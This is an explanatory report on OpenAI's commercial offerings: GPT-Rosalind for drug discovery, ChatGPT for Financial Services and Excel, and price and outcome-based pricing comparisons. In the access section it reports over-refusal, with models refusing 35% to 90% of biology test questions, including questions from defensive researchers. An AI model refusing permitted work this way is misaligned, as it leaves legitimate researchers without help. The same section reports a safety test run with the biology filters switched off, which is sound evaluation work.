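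Google has been in the field longer than OpenAI. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Quartz, 2026). Google also offers Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses. According to R&D World, it took two days to produce a top suggestion that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. This suggestion resembles GPT-Rosalind's about the mouse brain, except that researchers had already done the experiments for Co-Scientist's.

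OpenAI sells tools to drug companies and so far does not develop drugs itself. Altman has suggested that OpenAI could take royalties, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). By contrast, Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company founded in 2021, develops its own drugs and also works on drugs for partners such as Eli Lilly and Novartis.

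OpenAI also competes with smaller specialist companies. When news of GPT-Rosalind came out in April, shares of Recursion and Schrödinger, which use software to discover drugs, each fell more than 5%, according to Quartz. Shares of IQVIA and Charles River Laboratories, which run trials and laboratory studies for other companies, fell about 3%. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that AI threatens the computer work more than the physical work. Drug makers have been willing to pay specialists, though. Eli Lilly agreed a $2.75 billion deal with Insilico Medicine a month before the GPT-Rosalind news, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Pharma Giants With Purpose-Built AI Model*.

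### Who may use it, and what the limits cost

OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind because the knowledge that helps someone make a medicine can also help someone make a biological weapon. For example, a vaccine researcher and a person trying to make a virus more dangerous would both need to know how the virus avoids the immune system. The concern also applies to general models. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes testing that model with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biology requests turned off. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of relevant knowledge, and it was also good at protein-design work.

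OpenAI checks customers before giving them access to GPT-Rosalind. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules to prevent misuse, and let only approved staff use the model in a secure system. A large drug company already has staff to handle such requirements, but a start-up with three scientists may have to write its first security policy before it can use the model.

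Researchers who use general models instead may get refusals. In another report, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. These tests cover sensitive skills, so an ordinary biologist would probably see fewer refusals. But someone who studies dangerous viruses in order to stop them would see them often.

OpenAI has reduced some of these costs. Approved organisations without a business account can use a workspace that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October, and AiSeek reports that qualifying American university laboratories can get up to 30 free accounts for up to a year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, another programme gives federal agencies early access for biological defence work. OpenAI also invites outside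 developers of defensive tools to apply to that programme.

It is unclear how much the restrictions improve safety. Biohub makes its protein model available to researchers everywhere, so limiting access to GPT-Rosalind does not stop anyone from designing proteins. The stronger argument for the restrictions is that a conversational model can explain each step to a beginner and help when an experiment goes wrong, while a specialist tool requires a user who knows what to ask for. GPT-Rosalind's biggest gain over GPT-5.5 was in that kind of laboratory help.

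### Is there a drug yet?

Nobody can yet credit an approved drug to OpenAI's models, and very probably not a late-stage trial either. OpenAI claims neither in its announcements about GPT-Rosalind, where it would have good reason to mention them. The timing also makes them unlikely, because a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from choice of target to approval. If a company chose a target with GPT-Rosalind's help in April 2026, the drug would win approval between 2036 and 2041 on that schedule.

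OpenAI's models may already have helped with trials of drugs they did not discover. Moderna and Sanofi were OpenAI partners before GPT-Rosalind existed, and their staff could have used ChatGPT to draft or check trial documents. That might bring a drug to patients a little sooner.

OpenAI argues that GPT-5 Pro can find new uses for existing drugs in diseases that lack good treatments, according to Axios. This would be the quickest route to a treatment, because doctors already know a good deal about the safety of an approved drug and a company can often skip some of the early work. The company would still have to show in a trial that the drug helps patients with the new disease.

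## What does OpenAI offer banks, insurers and investors?

OpenAI sells banks and investment firms a dedicated product, ChatGPT for Financial Services, which it announced on 10 September 2026. It also sells them a spreadsheet assistant, ChatGPT for Excel, and the same models and agents that other businesses use. ChatGPT for Financial Services does not yet cover insurance, so insurers such as Travelers build their own systems on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's main financial customers have published figures on usage and time saved, but none on profit.

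At the launch, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI had chosen to build specific products for industries including finance, cybersecurity and software engineering (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). He named only one of Friar's three examples, finance.

### From a spreadsheet add-in to a product for banks

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) announced a test version of the spreadsheet assistant on 5 March, and customers on every plan have had access since 5 May. The user describes a change in ordinary language, and ChatGPT asks permission before editing the workbook. It links its explanations to the cells it has read or changed. The calculations run in Excel, so the user can inspect every formula. OpenAI warned at launch that complex formulas might still need correcting by hand.

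On the same day, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to more suppliers of financial data, including Moody's, MSCI and Dow Jones Factiva. S&P Global (2026) had announced its own ChatGPT app in February. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model request information from other software. Customers often need their own licence for the data. LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, began by opening its analytics to users with licensed credentials, according to CDO Magazine. OpenAI gives the example of a licensed user asking for daily JPMorgan share prices for the last month. The connection can also supply the interest-rate data needed to value a bond.

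ChatGPT for Financial Services includes data from suppliers such as Daloopa, PitchBook, Crunchbase and LSEG News, and customers don't need separate contracts with them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026). OpenAI stores and indexes this data on its own systems, so ChatGPT can point to the exact table or passage behind a figure. For data that a bank already pays for, OpenAI is working with S&P Capital IQ, Moody's and others on a shared sign-in, so that the supplier recognises a banker who is logged in to ChatGPT. The product also has more than 50 connectors to other services.

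OpenAI designed the product with the investment bank Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore, and started with investment banking and equity research. The two firms' staff struggled most to get reliable data and produce good documents, so a bank can load its own Word, Excel and PowerPoint templates, and ChatGPT will put a valuation or client presentation in the house style. Forlini reports that the model behind the product, GPT-6 Astra, took about 10 minutes to make a few sample slides. Users can choose low, medium or high effort, and higher effort uses more tokens and costs more.

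A bank needs a ChatGPT Enterprise account and OpenAI's approval to buy the product. OpenAI hopes it will become the only product that banks with tens of thousands of employees need. A three-person advisory firm would find it easier to start with ChatGPT for Excel.

For the rest of a financial company, OpenAI offers its API, ChatGPT Work and Codex, which can also modernise old COBOL programs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes another way to deal with old systems. Bank employees still copy balances by hand from decades-old terminals into newer web forms. An agent that can operate both screens could do the copying without the bank having to replace the old system first. But the bank would still depend on that system, and would also have to supervise the agent.

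### Updating a company valuation

Suppose an equity analyst values a manufacturer at ten times its adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and companies often adjust it by adding back costs they consider unusual. When the manufacturer publishes its annual report, the analyst opens last year's workbook and asks ChatGPT to update it.

ChatGPT finds the new report and gets the prices of similar companies from a data supplier. The report shows an operating profit of $150 million and depreciation and amortisation of $40 million, so EBITDA is $190 million. The manufacturer adds back the $10 million it spent on closing a factory, which gives an adjusted figure of $200 million. ChatGPT enters the numbers and Excel recalculates. Ten times the adjusted figure is $2 billion. Subtracting net debt of $400 million leaves $1.6 billion for shareholders, or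 $16 for each of the 100 million shares.

The arithmetic is unlikely to go wrong, because Excel does it. The inputs need more care:

| Change to the inputs | Value per share |
|---|---|
| None: the company's own adjusted figures | $16.00 |
| Treat the factory closure as an ordinary cost | $15.00 |
| Include 5 million shares that employees could receive as pay | $15.24 |
| Use last year's net debt of $300 million by mistake | $17.00 |

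The debt mistake is easy to make because annual reports print two years side by side. With citations, the analyst can open the highlighted table and see that the number comes from the wrong column. How to treat the cost of the factory closure is a matter of judgement. If the manufacturer closes a factory every year, the cost is ordinary, but an accurate citation of the company's own adjustment would not reveal this.

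The analyst should also check that ChatGPT has written formulas instead of typing in results. If it typed $1.6 billion into a cell, the value per share would stay at $16 even after someone corrected the debt. Any slides and notes have to match the workbook too. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, found that agents often failed to keep their files consistent. Finally, the analyst has to defend using a multiple of ten. Using nine or eleven would move the value to $14 or $18, a bigger change than any in the table.

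### How good are the models at financial work?

ChatGPT for Excel launched with GPT-5.4, which scored 87.3% on OpenAI's internal test of investment-banking tasks, such as building a linked set of financial statements. GPT-5 scored 43.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.1% on the same test, according to The Decoder.

A month later, Lau and colleagues published much weaker results for the same model. They worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to write 100 tasks, which took bankers an average of five hours each and up to 21. In each task, an agent receives a request like one from a senior banker, along with company files, market data and regulatory filings. It then has to produce the requested spreadsheets, slides or reports. An automated grader checks the result against pass-or-fail criteria, usually more than 100 per task.

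GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models but failed nearly half the criteria, and bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. More than half of the bankers said they would still use the models' work as a starting point, which is closer to how a bank would use ChatGPT.

The bankers' verdict is more informative than the score, because a spreadsheet can score well despite a critical error. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). A spreadsheet that passed 20 minor checks worth 3 points each but failed one critical check worth 10 would score 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the failed check was whether the valuation used the right company's debt, the spreadsheet would be useless until someone fixed it.

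These results are several generations of models old, so GPT-6 Astra would probably do better. However, it did not do especially well on Finance Agent v2, a test that Vals AI released in May 2026 and has since retired. The test asks models to find information in financial documents and make calculations from it, according to LLM Stats' *Finance Agent v2*. Astra ranked 34th in Vals AI's results, scoring 53.5% at a cost of $6.82 a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.0% at $0.28 a test.

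The ranking looks worse than the score, because fewer than four percentage points separated 17th place from 34th. The costs differ much more, by a factor of about 24. OpenAI says Astra is state of the art at retrieving information, financial reasoning and producing documents, but these results give little support to the first two claims. In ChatGPT for Financial Services, though, Astra has OpenAI's indexed data and improved connectors, which could make it more accurate.

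Buyers have noticed that the best model varies by task. Model ML, which sells AI to financial firms, tests new models to decide which to use for each task and where a cheaper one is good enough. A bank that did the same might use Luna to collect figures from 200 filings and Astra to draft the analysis.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* found that, on an earlier version of the test, models did best at simple retrieval, which is easy for analysts but takes a lot of their time. Full reports are harder for models. On another test, Deep FinResearch Bench, reports written by AI scored 2.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.84 for those by professional analysts, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*.

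These tests leave out most of what banks and insurers do, including retail banking, claims and checks for money laundering. They also don't measure whether an investment recommendation made money. The test by Lau and colleagues comes closest to real work, but it covers only the work of junior investment bankers, and its instructions are more detailed than an experienced banker would need.

A bank would also want to know how long people take to check and correct the output. If a five-hour task comes back in 20 minutes and needs two hours of checking, the bank saves 2 hours 40 minutes. If a hidden error takes six hours to find, doing the work by hand would have been quicker.

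### What customers have reported

BBVA is OpenAI's best-documented financial customer. According to OpenAI, the bank gave ChatGPT accounts to 3,300 employees in May 2024, expanded to 11,000, and then began extending them to all 120,000 employees in 25 countries. OpenAI (2026) reported that about 100,000 employees had ChatGPT accounts by June 2026.

Not all BBVA account holders are active users. When the bank had 11,000 licences, it said more than 80% of holders used them every day. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (November 2025) put weekly use at 83%. The figure for June 2026 was just over 70%, which OpenAI called weekly in one place and monthly in another. A fall is normal when a company extends a tool from its keenest employees to everyone, and 70% of 100,000 is still about 70,000 people.

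The time saved is less certain. BBVA's employees reported saving nearly three hours a week when the bank had 11,000 licences. OpenAI reported three hours in November 2025 and about three hours in June 2026, after many more employees had been given access. Both times, it also said that employees had built more than 20,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, with about 4,000 in frequent use, so it may have repeated older results in June. People also tend to misjudge how long a task would have taken without ChatGPT, and may forget to count the time they spent checking its answers.

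If 70,000 employees did save three hours a week each, they would save 210,000 hours a week, equivalent to more than 5,000 full-time jobs. This would raise BBVA's profit only if the bank employed fewer people or if employees used the time to earn the bank more. BBVA says it is aiming for the second. According to Economía Digital's *BBVA reivindica la IA como “una gran oportunidad”* (2026), the bank said in September that its managers save three to four hours of administration a week, which they can spend on customers.

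BBVA's results for individual jobs are easier to interpret. In Peru, more than 3,000 employees use an assistant that cut the average time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to about one, a reduction of about 87%. This is slightly more than the "roughly 80%" OpenAI gives. BBVA could make this result more convincing by showing that the faster answers were as accurate as the old ones.

Another assistant drafts replies to branch managers' legal questions. A team of nine receives about 40,000 a year, roughly 20 per person each working day, so even a draft that needs editing would help.

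#### Travelers, State Farm and Goldman Sachs

Travelers, an American insurer, uses OpenAI's models in a voice assistant that takes calls about car damage, answers questions about the policy and files the claim. OpenAI (2026) reports that Travelers extended the assistant from eight states to the whole country within two months, and that 85% to 90% of customers who use it complete their claim with it. Travelers chose OpenAI after extensive testing, according to Claims Journal (2026), and callers can ask for a person at any point.

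That percentage covers people who used the assistant, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of callers did. It also doesn't say what happened to the other 10% to 15%. They may have asked for a human, decided the damage was too small to claim for, or misunderstood what their policy covers.

The financial effect is probably modest so far. Travelers paid more than $23 billion on more than 1.5 million claims last year, or about $15,000 each. A shorter call saves a tiny fraction of that. The insurer would gain more from AI that helped it assess repair costs accurately or detect fraud, but the assistant is used to register claims.

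State Farm is at a much earlier stage. It is the largest provider of car and home insurance in the United States, with more than 62,000 employees and 96 million policies and accounts. In February, Park (2026), its head of technology, wrote in *State Farm® Advances AI Vision Through Collaboration with OpenAI* that the company was "just beginning to explore" the relationship. Park hoped that agents would find answers in seconds instead of minutes. In June, Insurance Journal's *The Big Dog Is Off the Tech Porch* (2026) was still describing State Farm's aims rather than results.

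OpenAI counted Goldman Sachs among its new customers in April, but Dresser gave no user numbers or results. Goldman does not rely on one supplier. In June 2025 its internal assistant gave employees a choice of models, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 the bank was planning to use Anthropic's Claude to account for trades and take on new clients (AI News, 2026). It is therefore unclear how much of the bank's AI work OpenAI gets.

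### Confidentiality, records and responsibility

OpenAI lets a bank set up separate workspaces for groups that must not share information, and control which roles can use each application. For example, a bank's merger advisers may know that one company plans to buy another, but their colleagues who publish research on those companies must not know. If both groups used an AI system that could search every file, it might reveal the deal in answer to an innocent question. The bank also has to separate the data it connects to each workspace, since two workspaces linked to the same shared drive would offer little protection.

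OpenAI's promises to financial firms about encryption, training and data retention are much like those for GPT-Synopsys. But these firms often have to keep business communications and produce them for investigations, so they can't delete everything quickly. OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets them export "supported" logs to the systems they already use for audits. A compliance team would have to check whether those logs include everything it must keep, such as the prompts an analyst typed in Excel and the figures ChatGPT fetched in reply.

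OpenAI sells these controls with its general products, and its finance page does not list a separate agent for compliance work. A bank that wants one can build it with the API or with Frontier, which gives each agent guardrails aimed at regulated companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

Supervisors' expectations about models are harder to meet. Supervisors generally want a bank to test a model before relying on it for important decisions, record its weaknesses and keep checking it. OpenAI plans to add newer models to ChatGPT for Financial Services as it releases them. That will please a banker who drafts slides, but a risk team that has spent two months approving a model for credit decisions may have to repeat much of the work when the model changes.

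Lenders in the United States also have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A language model can always write a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what produced its decision. It is therefore safer to have the model collect facts from an applicant's accounts and leave the decision to a conventional credit model or a person.

Insurers have similar obligations. In July 2024, New York's financial regulator gave them guidance on using AI and outside data about consumers, according to TechInformed. The article cites this guidance as context for State Farm's promise of "rigorous security and oversight".

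A firm remains responsible for the advice it gives. If a bank sends a client a valuation based on the wrong year's debt, the client will blame the bank, whichever software found the number. OpenAI sensibly started with investment banking and equity research, where a professional normally reviews the work before a client sees it. Travelers has taken on more risk, because its assistant speaks directly to customers and helps them decide whether to file a claim. If it wrongly told a customer that the policy didn't cover some damage, there might be no employee on the call to correct it.

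### Anthropic and the data suppliers

Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for financial analysis in July 2025, 14 months before OpenAI's dedicated product. It also had Claude in Excel, a direct competitor to ChatGPT for Excel, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT tools for financial services*. In May 2026, Anthropic added ten ready-made finance agents and a data partnership with Moody's, according to CallSphere's *Claude Opus 4.7 Tops Vals AI Finance Agent Benchmark at 64.37%*.

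The insurer AIG, an Anthropic customer, made its underwriting reviews five times faster and raised the accuracy of its data from 75% to more than 90%, according to Gadget Review's *Anthropic Slams Wall Street With a $285 Wake-Up Call*. This is closer to an insurer's core business than a shorter phone call, because underwriters decide which risks to insure and at what price. Better data could therefore reduce losses as well as labour. But Gadget Review doesn't explain how AIG measured either improvement, and neither is better verified than BBVA's three hours.

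The data included with OpenAI's product gives banks a reason to choose it, particularly smaller banks with few subscriptions. It gives OpenAI little protection against competitors, because data suppliers want to sell to everyone. Moody's works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and suppliers that use MCP can connect the same service to different models with little extra work. LSEG also buys from OpenAI, and agreed to give 4,000 of its employees ChatGPT Enterprise.

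Travelers, which has an OpenAI voice assistant, has also arranged AI assistants from Anthropic for 10,000 employees. Its engineers finished TravelersLLM, the company's own language model for insurance, in the summer of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM* (2026).

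## Can OpenAI undercut open models and charge for results?

OpenAI's Luna was much cheaper than GLM 5.3 when Friar compared them in September 2026, but most jobs would cost even less on a smaller version of GLM that Z.ai had released two weeks earlier. OpenAI is also trying outcome-based pricing, or charging for results. It has reportedly offered this to only a few large customers, and its published research doesn't show how much money customers earn or save from its products.

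### The price of Luna

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in early July 2026 at $1.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 API Prices by Up to 80%* (2026). On 30 July it cut these prices to $0.20 and $1.20. Amazon, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Bedrock, made the same 80% cut that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, but did not change the price of its strongest model, Sol.

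OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the 80% cut in Luna's price to greater efficiency. The largest cost saving it specifies is 20%, which came partly from having Sol rewrite the software that runs the models on chips. That saving alone can't pay for the price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings, started with a large profit margin on Luna, or accepted a smaller one. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to Chinese competition, and notes that the cut came three weeks after launch, when price cuts often take months.

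The cut looks less dramatic next to the price of an older model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier families, and GPT-5.4 nano costs $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output. So OpenAI launched Luna at about five times the price of its earlier small model, then cut the price almost to the old level. Customers presumably now get a much better model for about the same money.

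### Is Luna cheaper than GLM 5.3?

Cloud providers usually charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and the provider has stored. Caching matters a great deal for agents, because an agent on a long task resends much of the same text with every request.

The table below includes a sample job in which an agent reads 2 million new tokens, re-reads 8 million cached ones and writes 1 million. LLM Reference's *GLM-5.3 on Z.ai* lists Z.ai's prices, and CloudPrice's *GLM-5.3* lists those of two cheaper hosts, Aiand and Aihubmix. Doubleword, another host, publishes its own prices.

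| Model and host | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Sample job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $1.76 |
| GLM 5.3, Z.ai | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $9.28 |
| GLM 5.3, Doubleword | $1.40 | $0.28 | $4.40 | $9.44 |
| GLM 5.3, Aihubmix | $1.13 | $0.282 | $3.94 | $8.46 |
| GLM 5.3, Aiand | $1.00 | $0.30 | $4.00 | $8.40 |
| GLM 5.3, Doubleword, results within 24 hours | $0.70 | $0.14 | $2.20 | $4.72 |

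Luna's price for the job is about a fifth of the lowest price for an immediate answer from GLM 5.3. OpenAI charges extra for storing input in the cache and for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, but even if every request were that long, the job would cost only about $3. The Doubleword and CloudPrice lists are undated, so those hosts may have charged something different on 8 September, but Friar would be wrong only if they had charged far less.

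Models also differ in how many tokens they use. At these prices, Luna would lose its advantage on the sample job only if it used nearly five times as many tokens as GLM 5.3. Some indirect evidence suggests it wouldn't. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Sol used fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.2, the previous version of GLM. But Sol is larger than Luna, and a small model may need more steps to reach the same answer.

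Quality could matter more. Friar argued in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) that customers should divide the full cost of the work, including checking and retries, by the number of tasks done well enough. Suppose Luna succeeds at the sample job half the time and GLM 5.3 nine times in ten, and an employee's time to check each attempt costs $6. Each success then costs $15.52 with Luna and $16.00 with GLM at Aiand, which removes nearly all of Luna's cost advantage. If software can check the results for almost nothing, Luna is still much cheaper, at $3.52 per success against $9.33.

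Those success rates are invented, and Luna is not a weak model. It scored 52 at its highest effort setting on an index of difficult tests, compared with 61 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*.

Friar's comparison was accurate but favoured OpenAI, because she set its small model against Z.ai's large one. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, according to modelcompare.dev's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Flash uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token, which makes it cheap to run. Both Doubleword and SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3-Flash* list it at $0.15 for input, $0.03 for cached input and $0.50 for output. The sample job would cost $1.04 at those hosts, about 40% less than on Luna. Z.ai charged half as much as the hosts in late August, according to LLM Reference's *GLM-5.3-Flash on Z.ai*. Luna would be cheaper than the two hosts only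 for an agent that re-read more than 70 cached tokens for every token it wrote.

On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The two hosts charge more for Flash's input and the same for its output. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Luna, at higher effort, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

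Flash came out 27 days after OpenAI's July price cut, and GPT-6 Luna came out 27 days after Flash. OpenAI can compete with open-weight models on price, but a customer who chooses a model only for its low price may have reason to switch a month later.

### When does a price cut pay?

If customers pay a fifth of the old price per token and use ten times as many tokens, roughly the increase Friar gave, revenue doubles. Usage had to rise fivefold to keep revenue the same.

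Profit also depends on what each token costs OpenAI to produce. Let *p* be the old price and *c* the cost, both per million tokens. If OpenAI sold 1 million tokens before the cut, its gross profit was *p* − *c*. On 10 million tokens at the new price, it is 10(0.2*p* − *c*), or 2*p* − 10*c*. Gross profit therefore rises only if *c* is less than *p*/9, about 56% of the new price.

The price of a million Luna output tokens fell from $6.00 to $1.20. If OpenAI sells ten times as many as before, its revenue doubles, but its profit rises only if a million tokens cost it less than 67 cents. At a cost of 50 cents, profit for every million tokens it sold before the price cut rises from $5.50 to $7.00. At 80 cents, it falls from $5.20 to $4.00. OpenAI has not published Luna's cost, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer.

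The calculation assumes that the cost per token stayed the same, that customers kept the same mix of input and output, and that they paid the list price for all the added use. The last assumption is probably wrong, because OpenAI also reduced how much Luna counts against the limits of paid Codex and ChatGPT Work subscriptions, and subscribers who use Luna more within those limits don't pay more. OpenAI also moved Auto-review, a safety check within its own products, from GPT-5.4 to Luna, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on its developer forum. Some of the growth in usage may come from that decision.

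Customers may also have moved work to Luna from OpenAI's more expensive models. Terra's output costs $12 per million tokens, ten times as much as Luna's. Suppose a customer who used to buy 1 million output tokens from Luna for $6 now buys 10 million for $12. OpenAI earns an extra $6 from Luna, but if half a million of the 9 million additional tokens (about 6%) would otherwise have come from Terra, it loses $6 in Terra sales and its total revenue doesn't change.

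The price cut could still pay off in the longer run, because some jobs are worth paying for only at the new price. A bank that would not pay $6,000 to summarise old customer records might pay $1,200. But the new price applied only to the last two days of July, so it explains almost none of the 32% growth in enterprise revenue from June to July.

### How charging for results works

Customers who pay per token pay for every attempt, including failures. Customers who pay per account pay the same amount however much their employees use the product. Under outcome-based pricing, customers pay only when the AI achieves a result that both sides agreed in advance to count as a success.

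Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI agent to answer 100,000 calls a month about cards and payments. The tokens for each call would cost the bank 40 cents at list price and cost OpenAI 25 cents to produce. OpenAI could instead charge 80 cents for each call the agent resolves without a human.

| Calls resolved | Bill by the token | Bill by result | OpenAI's profit by the token | OpenAI's profit by result |
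|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $40,000 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $39,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 30% | $40,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 | −$1,000 |

The bank pays more if the agent works well, but it also saves more on staff and doesn't pay for failures. OpenAI takes on the risk of failure, so it has a stronger reason to make the agent reliable. It also has a reason to use fewer tokens, whereas under token pricing it earns more when the agent uses more.

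Outcome-based pricing could also protect OpenAI from the kind of price competition Luna faces. If the cost of a call fell from 25 cents to 10, OpenAI's profit at a 50% success rate would double to $30,000. That gain would last until the bank renegotiated or a competitor offered the same work for 60 cents a call.

### Why results are hard to price

The two sides have to decide what counts as a resolved call. A caller who hangs up in frustration may look much like one who got an answer. The agent's performance can also appear to change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the bank improves its app, customers will stop calling with easy questions, and the agent will resolve a smaller share of its calls because the remaining ones are harder. The payments company Stripe warns sellers about this attribution problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*.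 A rise in sales, for example, may come from a marketing campaign or the time of year rather than the software.

Chip design has a similar problem with the starting point. A chip company could pay OpenAI for each percentage point of area that a model removes from a circuit, which engineers could measure after layout. But as with Jalapeño, the saving would depend on how well optimized the original was, so the companies would first have to agree on that. They would also have to agree on what to pay for an improvement that the engineers had already planned.

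Charging for results is difficult in drug discovery because payment would be delayed and uncertain. Suppose a drug company promises OpenAI $50 million if a drug wins approval in ten years, and the chance of approval is one in ten. The expected payment is $5 million, but at a discount rate of 20% a year it is worth only about $0.8 million today. OpenAI's president considers two years an eternity, so the company is unlikely to rely on many such contracts. OpenAI could ask for smaller payments at earlier stages, such as when a molecule passes its first laboratory tests, but passing those stages is weaker evidence that the drug will help anyone.

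Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026) adds that these contracts take longer to negotiate, because finance and legal departments get involved, and that the computing cost of each success can vary a lot. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* expects the pricing to speed up sales, since a company that can't forecast its token bill may run a trial indefinitely instead of signing. Both could be true, because a finance director may approve the idea quickly and the lawyers may then spend months defining success.

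Sharing revenue with a software partner is different from charging for results. OpenAI and Synopsys will divide what customers pay for GPT-Synopsys, and a customer may owe the full amount even if no circuit improves. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief also expected licensing and agreements based on intellectual property in fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling (Friar, 2026). For example, the drug royalties that Altman has suggested would give OpenAI a share of its customer's revenue.

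### What companies have tried

According to PYMNTS, The Information reported on 30 August 2026 that OpenAI had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI did its job. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, but it fits Hu's account of a talk Friar gave nine days later. The example was a customer-support conversation that the AI handled from start to finish. OpenAI has not announced the option, and TNW notes that the customers, prices and terms are unknown. No report mentions such a contract in chip design or drug discovery.

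OpenAI's Presence service, through which it builds and runs agents for large organisations, would suit outcome-based pricing. Each agent starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing issues or supporting insurance claims, and OpenAI and the customer agree on success criteria and initial workflows before launch. The price is specific to each customer, but OpenAI has not said that any of them pays by result. BBVA is helping OpenAI design voice services for financial customers, so the bank example above is plausible.

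Most of OpenAI's sales are still priced conventionally. On 10 September the US government announced that federal agencies would stop paying OpenAI $1 a year under a pilot scheme and start paying for what they use, at half the standard price and with no licence fee, according to 金融界's *OpenAI结束每年1美元政府试点 转用量定价联邦雇员享五折* (2026). Agencies will pay for usage whether or not the answers are useful.

Other software companies have more experience charging for results, mainly in customer service. Intercom charges 99 cents when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. According to Stripe, it at first counted only cases where the customer confirmed that the answer had worked. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, 22 cents more than it charged. Its chief executive says Fin later became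 as profitable as ordinary software. A company can start by charging less than its costs if its computing costs are falling and it has enough cash to cover the early losses.

Zendesk, a competitor, has a language model evaluate each conversation within 72 hours and bills for a resolution only after that, according to TNW. This catches some conversations wrongly counted as resolved, but Zendesk is still judging work it wants to be paid for, so a bank would probably want its own staff to check a sample.

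Pricing for AI agents is still unsettled. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, whether or not its agents solved the problem, and customers found this expensive and hard to predict. It then offered a price of about 10 cents per action, which customers also pay when the action fails. It now negotiates some contracts based on how much its AI raises revenue or cuts costs, according to PYMNTS.

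Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, predicted in July that corporate technology teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). The software industry expects a slower change. The Information describes a survey of 230 business software firms in which 5% charged for AI mainly by outcome and 31% expected to by mid-2029. Rike and Buchanan cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products already used outcome-based pricing, some of them alongside other methods. Among buyers, TNW reports that 43% prefer to pay for consumption and 27% for outcomes.

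### Do customers make money from AI?

In August 2026, OpenAI published *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which linked the ChatGPT Enterprise accounts of several hundred listed American companies to their financial results. Forlini (2026) pointed out in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the study found no statistically significant correlation between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used ChatGPT.

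That is correct, but it doesn't mean that using ChatGPT fails to raise revenue. Chatterji and colleagues tested whether companies that earned more per employee in one year used ChatGPT more in the next, after adjusting for size, assets and industry. The comparison therefore couldn't detect any effect of ChatGPT on later revenue. Fortune later updated Forlini's article to clarify that the revenue came before the use.

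The estimates are also imprecise. For a company with twice the revenue per employee of a similar company, the data are compatible with between about 10% fewer and about 16% more output tokens per employee. A modest relationship could go undetected in a sample of this size.

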